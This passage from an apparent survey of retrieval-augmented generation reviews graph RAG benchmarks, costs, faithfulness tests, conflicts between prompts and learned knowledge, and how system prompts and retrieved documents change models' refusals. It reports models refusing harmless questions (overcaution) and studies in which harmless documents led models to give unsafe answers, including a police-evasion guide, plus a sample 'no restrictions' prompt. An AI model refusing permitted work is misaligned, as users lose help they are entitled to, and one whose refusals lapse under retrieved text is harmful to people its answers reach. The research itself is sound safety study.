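A later paper, *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used questions with known answers to compare plain passage retrieval with several graph systems on old novels and medical guidelines. The plain system included a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retrieved passages. HippoRAG2, one of the graph systems, uses links between entities to choose passages but gives the generator the original text. The table shows answer accuracy in per cent.

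| Task | Novels: plain | Novels: Microsoft | Novels: HippoRAG2 | Medical: plain | Medical: Microsoft | Medical: HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 60.9 | 49.3 | 60.1 | 64.7 | 38.6 | 66.3 |
| Connecting several facts | 42.9 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 47.0 | 62.0 |
| Summarising | 51.3 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 41.9 | 63.1 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 53.1 | 68.1 |

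On the novels, a graph added about ten points when the answer required several facts, and none when it required one. On the medical texts, HippoRAG2 gained only three points on questions that required connecting facts, and Microsoft's system scored below plain retrieval on every task. How much a graph helps with complex questions therefore also depends on the documents and the system.

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on standard question sets in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. They scored some of the answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines how much of the given answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. Plain retrieval scored 64.8 on Natural Questions, where one passage usually suffices. Microsoft's system scored 63.0 when it searched around the entities in the question and 54.5 when it used only high-level community reports. A system that gave the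 generator bare triples scored 34.3, and adding the text behind the triples raised this to 50.3. One reason for the low scores is that the extracted graph contained only 65.5 per cent of the entities that answered these questions.

The largest gain came on questions about time in a set of news questions that require several documents. Accuracy on these was 30.7 per cent with plain retrieval, 50.6 per cent with the entity search and 53.3 per cent with the community reports. But the set also includes questions that the documents cannot answer, for which the correct response is that there is not enough information. On those, accuracy was 96.0 per cent with plain retrieval, 80.1 per cent with the entity search and only 19.3 per cent with the community reports. The model may have declined to answer so rarely with the community reports because a summary of a broad topic nearly always contains something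 that looks relevant.

Han and colleagues also repeated the kind of judging that Edge and colleagues had used, and found that swapping the order of the two answers could change the winner. The judge preferred plain retrieval to GraphRAG's community reports for comprehensiveness, but preferred GraphRAG for diversity. The comprehensiveness result contradicts the original evaluation, though Han and colleagues mostly asked about particular people or events rather than a whole collection.

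The two kinds of retrieval fail on different questions. In the news set, only Microsoft's system answered 13.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and only plain retrieval answered another 11.6 per cent correctly. In a test with a larger model, giving the generator the results of both improved on the better single method by 6.4 per cent, but required running both methods.

### What filtering changes

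Facts from a graph can also spoil an answer that the model would have got right. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (Guo, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) found that adding graph facts to the prompts of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights made 16.9 per cent of answers worse, even though the facts helped overall. Its filter first drops paths that receive little of the model's attention, then uses a language model to pick the best of the rest. With paths from *Reasoning on Graphs*, the filter raised F1 from 70.8 to 73.4 on one question set and from 55.0 to 57.3 on a harder one. A simpler filter, which kept the paths most similar to the question, lowered both scores slightly.

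Canedo's results suggest that irrelevant facts do little harm to newer models. He gave four models 50 triples per question, always including the path to the answer, and gradually replaced the other triples with facts about unrelated entities. F1 stayed at about 58 throughout. When he replaced the path as well, F1 fell to 0.5 for models told to use only the supplied facts.

The two studies used models of different ages, and Guo and colleagues also tested false facts, which can mislead in a way that irrelevant ones cannot. Even so, Canedo's results show that the larger risk is filtering out a necessary triple, which can lose the answer, whereas removing 20 useless ones saves some tokens. Similarity filters are especially risky for two-hop questions, because they may remove the triple about Austen's birthplace when it does not mention *Lady Susan*.

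### What a graph costs

Prasad and colleagues rate surface-level control as needing few resources. That is plausible when the graph already exists, because the program only looks up a few triples and adds them to the prompt. Building a graph takes much more computation, since a language model has to process the whole collection before the first question. Edge and colleagues needed 281 minutes to index the podcasts. Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare a collection for plain retrieval and 5,560 seconds for Microsoft's system, about 41 times as long.

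*RAGU* (2026) estimates that Microsoft's method uses about 40,000 tokens per document, which costs roughly 10 cents with GPT-4o, or $10,000 for 100,000 documents. A small model specialised in extraction would reduce that total to about $100. The estimate for Microsoft's system is only an order-of-magnitude figure, but it suggests that the choice of extraction model affects cost more than the decision to use a graph. But cheaper extraction may give a worse graph. When Han and colleagues built the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on the news questions rose from 71.2 to 75.1 per cent.

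Token use per question varies even more. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on novels, plain retrieval used 879 tokens on average and HippoRAG2 used 1,008. Microsoft's system used 38,707 with the entity search and 331,375 with the community reports.

A graph can also shorten prompts, because triples take less space than passages. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) reports an average of 875 tokens per prompt with a graph and 2,814 with passages. Extracting the graph from 51 million characters of text cost €72.26. At an assumed price of €1 per million tokens, the shorter prompts would save about 0.2 cents per question, which would cover the extraction cost after about 37,000 questions. This estimate excludes the cost of training a separate network to encode the graph and of updating the graph when documents change.

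Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, added up the language-model charges for building and querying each system, using 20 documents and 120 questions. Plain retrieval cost $0.139. Their own graph system, EffiRAG, cost about three times as much, at $0.408, and the established LightRAG cost $0.952. A language model comparing the answers preferred EffiRAG's on 58 questions and plain retrieval's on 15, with no consistent preference on the other 47. A more expensive graph does not guarantee better answers, since LightRAG's lost to EffiRAG's on 93 questions and won on 7.

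EffiRAG uses the graph to find passages, then gives the generator the original text. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the generator only the graph facts. This halved the cost, but the judge preferred the version with text in 195 of 240 decisions. A short relation can leave out a date, a condition or a negation.

### What a visible path shows

The full title of *Reasoning on Graphs* describes its reasoning as "faithful and interpretable", and a path is easy to read. Someone who sees the answer "Steventon" beside the two triples about Austen can check each fact separately. If one is wrong, they know which entry to correct.

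However, a path, like a link in an AI Overview, does not show whether the model used it. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scores methods by where their answers come from. An answer gets full credit if a program reads it directly from the graph, and less if the graph supplies only candidates and the model chooses among them using learned knowledge.

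Canedo's experiments show that displaying retrieved facts could mislead readers. He gave models the graph for a different question but allowed them to use their own knowledge. They scored 0.6 on questions they could not answer without a graph and 55.1 on questions they could, so many correct answers would have appeared beside irrelevant facts.

Canedo gave the models a stricter instruction to use only the supplied facts. With this instruction, they scored 3.5 when given no facts and 57.9 when given the right ones. Most of the correct answers must therefore have depended on the graph, although this comparison cannot show which ones.

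Asking the model to cite its evidence is not fully reliable. When Canedo had the models list the triples they had used, on average only 85 per cent of the cited triples matched one in the prompt.

Software that draws a path after the fact can also choose the wrong one. Suppose the graph records that Austen wrote *Lady Susan* in Steventon. The shortest path from the book to the answer is then a single step, but it shows where she wrote the book, not where she was born. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) found that such mismatches are common on longer questions. On four-hop questions, only 13 per cent of the triples on the shortest paths belonged to the correct reasoning.

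A better test is to remove a fact and see whether the answer changes. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, delete one entity or relationship at a time, generate a new answer, and calculate

importance = 1 − similarity(original answer, new answer)

If deleting "Jane Austen" gives an answer with a similarity of 0.4 to the original, her importance is 0.6. If deleting "Cassandra Austen" gives a similarity of 0.97, Cassandra's importance is 0.03. The program then divides every score by the highest one, so the scores become 1 and 0.05.

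This tests the effect of each fact directly, but the final division can mislead. If the model can answer without the graph, deleting any one fact will leave the answer almost unchanged. The raw scores might be 0.02 and 0.01, yet the division still gives the first fact a 1, so users should see the raw scores too. The method also needs an extra answer for every item it tests, which means 50 more answers for 50 triples. Li and colleagues chose LightRAG because Microsoft's system would have been too expensive to run so often.

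In their evaluation, deleting entities identified the important items with an F1 of 62, compared with 54 for a method that deletes words from ordinary passages. However, they counted an item as important if its text resembled the answer. "Steventon" would easily qualify by that standard, but the triple linking *Lady Susan* to Austen might not, even though the reasoning needs both. The researchers list this reliance on similarity as a limitation.

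These tests cannot detect errors in the graph itself. Suppose a user asks when Quantum Systems stopped owning NeoChip. The system could show the extracted relationship as its evidence, and a deletion test could confirm that the answer depended on it. But the original passage gives no end date for the ownership, and a reader would have to open it to find that out.

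## What prompts and retrieved text change inside a language model

A link in an AI Overview or a path from a knowledge graph does not show how much the added text influenced the answer. Researchers have studied that influence by giving a model text that contradicts what it learned and recording which version it repeats, or by comparing the model's internal states with and without the added text.

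### When the prompt contradicts the model

The standard test contradicts a fact that the model has probably learned. For example, a researcher writes in the prompt that the capital of Poland is London, then asks the model for the capital. If the model answers "London", it has followed the prompt, and if it answers "Warsaw", it has used learned knowledge.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 47,299 prompts of this kind to 31 open models. On average, the models gave the real capital 30 per cent of the time. In similar tests, they gave the learned answer 7 per cent of the time for company headquarters and 58 per cent for official languages. Larger models gave the learned answer more often, partly because they had learned more answers. Some of the smallest models could not name the author in any of the book questions even without a false statement, so they had no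 learned answer for the prompt to override.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger models on 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works. In one version, a false statement came directly before the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and the next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false statement and asked again. A further version used 100 of the questions and included the false statement, but told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false statement.

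| Model | False statement alone | After the model's own answer, obscure facts | After the model's own answer, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

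A single false sentence nearly always determined the answer when the model had not yet given one. After the model had answered, famous facts (measured by Wikipedia page views) were harder to override than obscure ones, probably because training data repeats them more often. The difference was small only for Gemini. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same effect for frequently mentioned countries in only 17 of their 31 models, and not in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

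Many of these answers did not replace correct ones. With no false statement in the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 40 per cent. But when the prompt added only a reminder of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false statement about 98 per cent of the time, whether or not that answer had been right. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement in 83 per cent of cases where its earlier answer had been wrong and 57 per cent where it had been right.

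### How the wording tips the balance

Older studies of this conflict seem to disagree. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their learned answer about 47 per cent of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed a contradicting passage about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the passages. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing text, so the other details still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false claim throughout.

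In a more direct test, Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. This made the false answer more common in all 31 models, typically by 19 percentage points. Putting unrelated text about plant cells between the statement and the question had no consistent effect. It raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent in one Pythia model but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one Ministral model.

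The phrasing of the question mattered even more. Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but it did so 95 per cent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country. The tests used plain text instead of the chat format that such models normally receive, so the effect may differ in a chat product. Still, a result from a single prompt format shows little about how a model handles conflicts in general.

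Explicit instructions also had a large effect. In Jeripity Venkata's test, all five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6.1 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8 per cent of the time. An operator can therefore largely control which source a model uses with one sentence, at least in models that follow instructions well. But telling a model to trust the document helps when the model's knowledge is out of date and does harm when the document is false, and the operator often doesn't know in advance which is the case.

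Outdated knowledge may also be the hardest kind to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that contradicting text changed models' answers less for facts that change often than for facts that never change. This is a problem for RAG because changing facts are a main reason to use it. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using Wikidata edit counts to estimate how often facts change, but those questions were mostly about stable facts such as a film's director.

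Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate the problem. In a collection of real web evidence for checking claims, direct conflicts with learned knowledge were rare. Models made more use of assertive, direct text, such as articles from fact-checking sites, and were less faithful to long documents. The percentages from the altered-fact tests therefore describe how models behave when a conflict occurs, but not how often conflicts occur in deployed systems.

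### Measuring change layer by layer

A model's answer alone does not show how much an instruction changed the computation that produced it. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied system prompts, the instructions an operator places before the user's message. They ran 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 100 queries, giving each model every query once with each of 20 system prompts and once without any.

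At each layer, they put the internal states from the run without a system prompt into a table X and those from the run with one into a table Y. Each row holds the state of one token, and each column holds one of the numbers that make up a state. After subtracting each column's average, they compared the tables with a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

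Each entry of YᵀX is found by taking one column from each table, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and compares how the tokens relate to one another in the two runs. It is 1 if tokens with similar states in one run also have similar states in the other, and the differences between tokens keep the same proportions.

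Suppose a query has three tokens and each token's state is a single number. Without a system prompt, the states are 1, 2 and 3, and subtracting their average gives X = (−1, 0, 1). With a system prompt, they are 3, 3 and 6, and subtracting their average gives Y = (−1, −1, 2). Then YᵀX is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, XᵀX is 2, and YᵀY is 6, so CKA is 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75.

Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average CKA over the 100 queries fell below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997, so ordinary noise would rarely push a layer below this cut-off. But the percentage of layers counted as altered depends on the cut-off. For OLMo-2-7B, the most strongly affected model, it was 54.5 per cent at 0.90 and 81.8 per cent at 0.99.

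The results for the 14 smaller models differed greatly by type of instruction:

| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject area | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
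| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Length does not explain the pattern, because the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts. Larger models showed a similar contrast. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, persona prompts altered 81.5 per cent of layers, while safety prompts altered 9.1 per cent.

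Usama and Chang used activation patching to check whether the altered layers affect the output. They ran a model with a system prompt but overwrote its states at the five most altered layers with states from a run without the prompt. They then did the same at the five least altered layers. They used ten programming tasks and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. Patching the most altered layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, it changed the share by more than 42 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for the least altered layers.

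This is good evidence that the altered layers matter for format and style. It does not show which layers matter for refusing a harmful request, because none of the ten tasks was harmful.

### Do models act on safety instructions?

Usama and Chang conclude that models read safety instructions but do not act on them deeply. To test the first claim, they trained a simple classifier to identify which of five types of system prompt a model had received, using the change in the model's internal states. It was right 97.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 21 per cent by chance. However, the same system prompts probably appeared in both its training and test data, so it may have learned to recognise particular wordings instead of safety instructions in general.

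The choice of queries makes the acting part more doubtful. The 100 queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, and Usama and Chang report no test with harmful requests. An instruction to refuse questions about hacking should have almost no effect on a request for a poem, whereas an instruction to write like Shakespeare should affect nearly every sentence. The small change might therefore mean that the models correctly followed an instruction that rarely applied to these queries.

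CKA can also miss changes that matter. If a safety prompt shifted every token's state by the same amount in the same direction, CKA would still be exactly 1. In the three-token example, adding 5 to each number would give 6, 7 and 8, and subtracting the average would again give −1, 0 and 1.

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that different safety prompts moved the internal states of eight models, each with about 7 billion weights, in similar directions, towards states that usually led to a refusal. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials, and examined only the final state of the last token, which directly determines the start of the answer.

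The effect on behaviour was often large. The safety prompt written for Llama 2 reduced compliance with harmful queries from 54 to 2 per cent in Orca 2 and from 67 to 12 per cent in OpenChat 3.5. But it also raised Llama 2's refusal rate for harmless queries from 4 to 21 per cent. The wording also mattered. A shortened version reduced one Mistral model's compliance only from 65 to 55 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the models' internal states already separated harmful from harmless queries quite well without a safety prompt, and that adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. The prompts seemed to make the models more likely to refuse without making them better at recognising harm.

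Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, reached a similar conclusion from the answers of 13 models. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless ones it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

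System prompts that stressed refusal gave an average c of 0.302, while those that stressed answering gave 0.553. Switching from an answering prompt to a refusing one involves the same trade-off as moving a filter's threshold. If d′ were 2.4 for both prompts, close to the values in the study, the switch would raise correct refusals from 74 to 82 per cent and mistaken refusals from 4 to 7 per cent.

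All 13 models refused more readily with the refusing prompts. d′ depended mainly on the model, and the type of prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect. The evidence is limited for the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave them only 28 to 30 requests.

Models therefore do act on safety instructions when a request calls for it. Usama and Chang may still be right that the change is narrow. They suggest this is why jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, keep working. An attacker might easily reverse a small shift towards refusal, but Usama and Chang tested no such attacks, so this remains a hypothesis.

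They also found that the prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely" altered the layers in almost the same pattern as the restrictive safety prompts, with a correlation of 0.997. They infer that both kinds of prompt use identical pathways. But CKA measures how much a layer changed, not in which direction, so pushes towards refusal and towards compliance could produce the same pattern.

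### What retrieved documents change

Retrieved documents show even more clearly that a small internal change can have a large effect. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) compared a model's final state at the last token of the prompt with and without a document, using three models and four sets of questions. The document was relevant (it supported the right answer), distracting (it resembled the question but did not help), or random (it came from a different question).

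A question counts as easy if the model could answer it correctly without a document and hard if it could not. The table shows percentages for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters on one dataset, TriviaQA.

| Document | Easy: correct | Easy: no answer given | Hard: correct | Hard: no answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 7.0 |
| Distracting | 8.5 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 74.2 |
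| Random | 1.7 | 97.6 | 0 | 98.1 |

Random documents changed the model's internal state a lot, and the model then nearly always declined to answer, even when it could have answered without a document. The refusals seem to come largely from the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The version of Gemma without that training still answered 89.4 per cent of the easy questions correctly when given a random document.

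Relevant documents changed the model's internal state surprisingly little. Yeh and Li conclude that such documents mostly confirm what a model has learned and have limited impact on hard questions, defined as those the model got wrong without a document. Their figures suggest a larger effect, since the model got 65.2 per cent of the hard questions right when given a relevant document.

One explanation is that the researchers reduced each state from thousands of numbers to the two dimensions along which the states varied most. The largest difference was probably between answering and declining to answer. Two states that lead to different answers could then lie close together, because both lead to an answer. The distance between them is a poor indicator of whether the answer is correct.

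In Llama 4, the internal states for random documents were distinct by layer 23 of 48, whereas those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35. In the last layers, the states with a relevant document moved back towards those without one. Yeh and Li interpret this as a sign that late layers rely more on learned knowledge.

Fouilhé and colleagues examined the same stage with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer to see which token already scores highest there. In their altered-fact tests, a clear preference for either the false or the real capital appeared only in the second half of the layers. Since the preference was often for the false capital, late layers do not simply restore learned knowledge.

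When a prompt contained one relevant document and three random ones, Gemma correctly answered 87.7 per cent of easy questions and 60.2 per cent of hard ones. This fits Canedo's finding that irrelevant facts do little harm as long as the necessary ones are present. Yeh and Li suggest that operators can often give the model more documents without strict filtering. But Llama 4 correctly answered only 43.8 per cent of the hard TriviaQA questions when given all 20 retrieved documents, compared with 62.8 per cent when given only a relevant one. Strict filtering may therefore help when the model does not already know the answer.

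### Where a control acts and how deep its effect goes

The word "shallow" can describe where a control acts or how much it changes the model. A system prompt acts only on the input, yet a persona can alter half of a model's layers. A relevant document barely moves the final state but can correct most of the wrong answers. Prasad and colleagues classify controls by where they act, so a control's class does not show how strong its effect is.

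Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, provide a direct comparison, because they changed both the evidence in the prompt and the internal state. They first ran questions alone and then with a false passage, such as one that gives Lyon as the capital of France. They located the layer where the average states of the two groups differed most in direction and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a list of numbers v, which they added to the state h of the prompt's last token:

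h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards its learned answer, and a negative α pushes it towards the passage. Prasad and colleagues place this technique, called activation steering, in the latent layer of their classification.

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer to 49.4 per cent of the test questions and its learned answer to 33.7 per cent. Steering towards the passage raised the share of answers that matched the passage to 55.5 per cent. Increasing the evidence in the prompt eightfold, without steering, raised it to 73.5 per cent. Adding evidence, the surface method, therefore had about four times the effect of steering, the latent method.

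This ratio does not hold in every model. In Qwen3-8B, steering towards the passage raised the share from 36.7 to 56.0 per cent, a much larger gain than in Llama. Steering can also push a model towards its learned answers without any change to the prompt, and in Gemma 2 it raised their share from 32.8 to 80.9 per cent. But unlike adding evidence to the prompt, steering requires access to the model's internal states.

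### Surface and deeper methods against loss of diversity

Groups of language models offer a harder test, because a control has to keep working over a long conversation. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to one another without a set topic. They turned each block of ten rounds into an embedding and measured how far the conversation had moved from its start:

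diversity within a run = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

Here e₁ is the embedding of the first block and eₜ is the embedding of a later one. Diversity across runs was measured the same way, by comparing separate conversations at the same point.

In 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds, the vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning soon stopped moving away from the start. The second half of a conversation was on average only 0.192 away in meaning from its first ten rounds. In a separate comparison on matched topics, human discussions on Reddit scored 0.14 higher in diversity than the models' text.

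Kong and colleagues then tried 13 interventions, which they divided into a surface group and a deeper group. The surface group includes changes to how the model picks tokens, which Prasad and colleagues would place in the trajectory layer. The deeper group includes some changes that leave each model's internal workings unchanged. The table lists the main interventions by what they change.

| Intervention | Group | What it changes | Effect on diversity of meaning |
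|---|---|---|---|
| New personas, or instructions to be diverse | Surface | Prompt | No reliable gain |
| Removing the memory of earlier rounds | Surface | Prompt | Lower |
| Very high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common | Surface | Choice of tokens | Much lower |
| Mixing different models | Deeper | Membership of the group | No reliable gain |
| Random outside material every 30 rounds | Deeper | Prompt | Fluctuations but no reliable gain |
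| Steering against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others | Deeper | Internal states | No reliable gain |
| Versions with weaker safety training | Deeper | Weights | No reliable gain |
| Training that rewards diverse output | Deeper | Weights | Higher across runs, but the text was nonsense |

Vocabulary can be a misleading measure of diversity. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4 use about 36 times as many different words, but reduced diversity within a run from 0.15 to 0.02, probably because the text became so random that all the blocks had similar embeddings.

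The training for diversity failed in a different way. It was the only intervention with a statistically significant gain, and only in the comparison across runs. When Kong and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that each conversation had broken down into repeated, often meaningless strings. The strings differed between conversations, which raised the score without producing a wider range of ideas.

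These results are evidence against the assumption that deeper interventions must work better, but they do not show that depth is irrelevant. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed moderate gains. The researchers tested steering on only one model, and they used it to reduce sycophancy rather than to increase diversity. Steering reduced sycophancy by 58 per cent, but sycophancy was apparently not the main cause of the convergence.

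Kong and colleagues suspect the models' own text is the cause, since each reply becomes part of later prompts. They replayed conversations through Llama 3 and examined 759 points where the model's attention returned to an earlier sequence. In 61.1 per cent of these cases, the earlier continuation was also the most probable next token. A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in a similar way. The weights stay fixed, so the narrowing comes from the prompt, where a short persona or an instruction to be diverse competes with the models' earlier text.

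## RAG-Safety-Bench: retrieved documents that weaken refusals

Safety prompts make models refuse more often. Retrieved documents can have the opposite effect, even when nothing in them is harmful.

Developers usually add retrieval to make a model more trustworthy. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard argument that outside information keeps answers accurate and current. It treats safety mainly as defence against attackers, who might, for example, plant a malicious document in the database. On this view, a company that controls its own documents faces little risk, because a model that refuses harmful requests should still refuse them after reading harmless text.

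### Safe documents and unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this expectation on eleven models with 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, including malware, fraud and physical harm. Each model answered every question first without documents, then with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. A keyword search picked the paragraphs from about 20 million. Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, classified the answers.

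Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, and the number of categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

To see whether harmful documents explained the unsafe answers, the researchers had two models check the documents, then reviewed by hand those that both had flagged. Only 5.3 per cent of the five-paragraph sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the models tested.

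| Model | No documents | Safe set of documents | Unsafe set of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe documents did much more damage per question, but they were rare. For Llama 3 8B the overall rate is

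0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5 = 7.5 + 1.7 = 9.2 per cent

so about 82 per cent of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. If safe documents had left the rate at 0.3 per cent, the total would have been only about 2 per cent.

This weakens the claim that surface-level control is easy to inspect. An operator could have read every paragraph that went into these prompts and found nothing wrong with most of them. Their effect on refusals shows up only in tests of the whole system.

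An and colleagues read a sample of the cases to see how harmless text led to harmful answers. In one, Llama 3 8B refused a request about evading the police, but wrote a guide when the same request came with five harmless paragraphs, some of them about car chases. Most of the advice came from the model's learned knowledge, although it had been told to use only the documents. The only recommendation it took from them was a tracking device that police attach to suspects' cars, which would hardly help anyone escape. An answer labelled "unsafe" is therefore not necessarily useful to a criminal.

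The researchers suspect that refusals weaken because safety training mostly uses bare requests, whereas a RAG prompt asks the model to summarise sources. A training experiment lends this some support. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that models gave harmful answers up to twice as often when they could run their own searches. They then trained a model with 7 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary and harmful questions, rewarding safe search queries as well as safe, helpful answers. Harmful answers fell by more than 90 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of a model trained for usefulness alone. Retrieval therefore need not weaken refusals, but this remedy required changing the model's weights.

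Three models did not fit the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe, and Zephyr was already so unsafe that documents made little difference. Gemma 7B appeared safe because it often declined to answer, even when the question was harmless. It declined 22.2 per cent of 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, while no other model declined more than 4.7 per cent. It often wrongly treated the documents as irrelevant.

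### Four versions of each question

Results like Gemma's are hard to interpret when the search, the documents and the model's skill all vary at once. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, hold more of this constant. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contain the answers, and used 346 of them, covering violent, sexual and non-violent crime, hate, weapons of mass harm, and self-harm. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights answered each question under four conditions:

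- with no documents
- with one article that contains at least part of the answer
- with two or three articles on the same topic that do not contain it
- with up to three random articles on harmless subjects such as gardening.

The researchers put the articles straight into the prompt. With a real search engine, a model might have seemed safe only because the search missed the dangerous article.

The first measure is accuracy, the percentage of responses that convey the specific information in a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with two human checkers 95 and 96 per cent of the time.

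| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The large jump in the second column for every model does not by itself show that refusals weakened, because the documents may also supply information the models lacked. On harmless questions from another benchmark, where refusals should have played little part, Llama's accuracy rose from 4.5 per cent without documents to 87.8 per cent with the answer present. Its 6.4 per cent on harmful questions may therefore reflect missing information as much as refusals.

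Comparing harmful with harmless questions is more informative. In the "answer present" condition, Qwen answered 82.4 per cent of harmless questions and 82.9 per cent of harmful ones correctly, and Ministral 84.4 and 90.7 per cent, so these two models seem to have withheld almost nothing. Llama and Phi-4 answered about 90 per cent of the harmless questions correctly but only 41 per cent of the harmful ones. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks differ in their questions and scoring, and 42 per cent of the articles in the "answer present" condition gave only a partial answer.

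When the answer was present, models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected models that use documents well to give away more harmful information. With only five models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

### Accurate answers and harmful answers

The second measure is judged harmfulness. Three safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, labelled every response, and a response counted as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. Across all models and conditions, 17.4 per cent of responses counted as harmful, whereas the accuracy figures in the table average 24.3 per cent.

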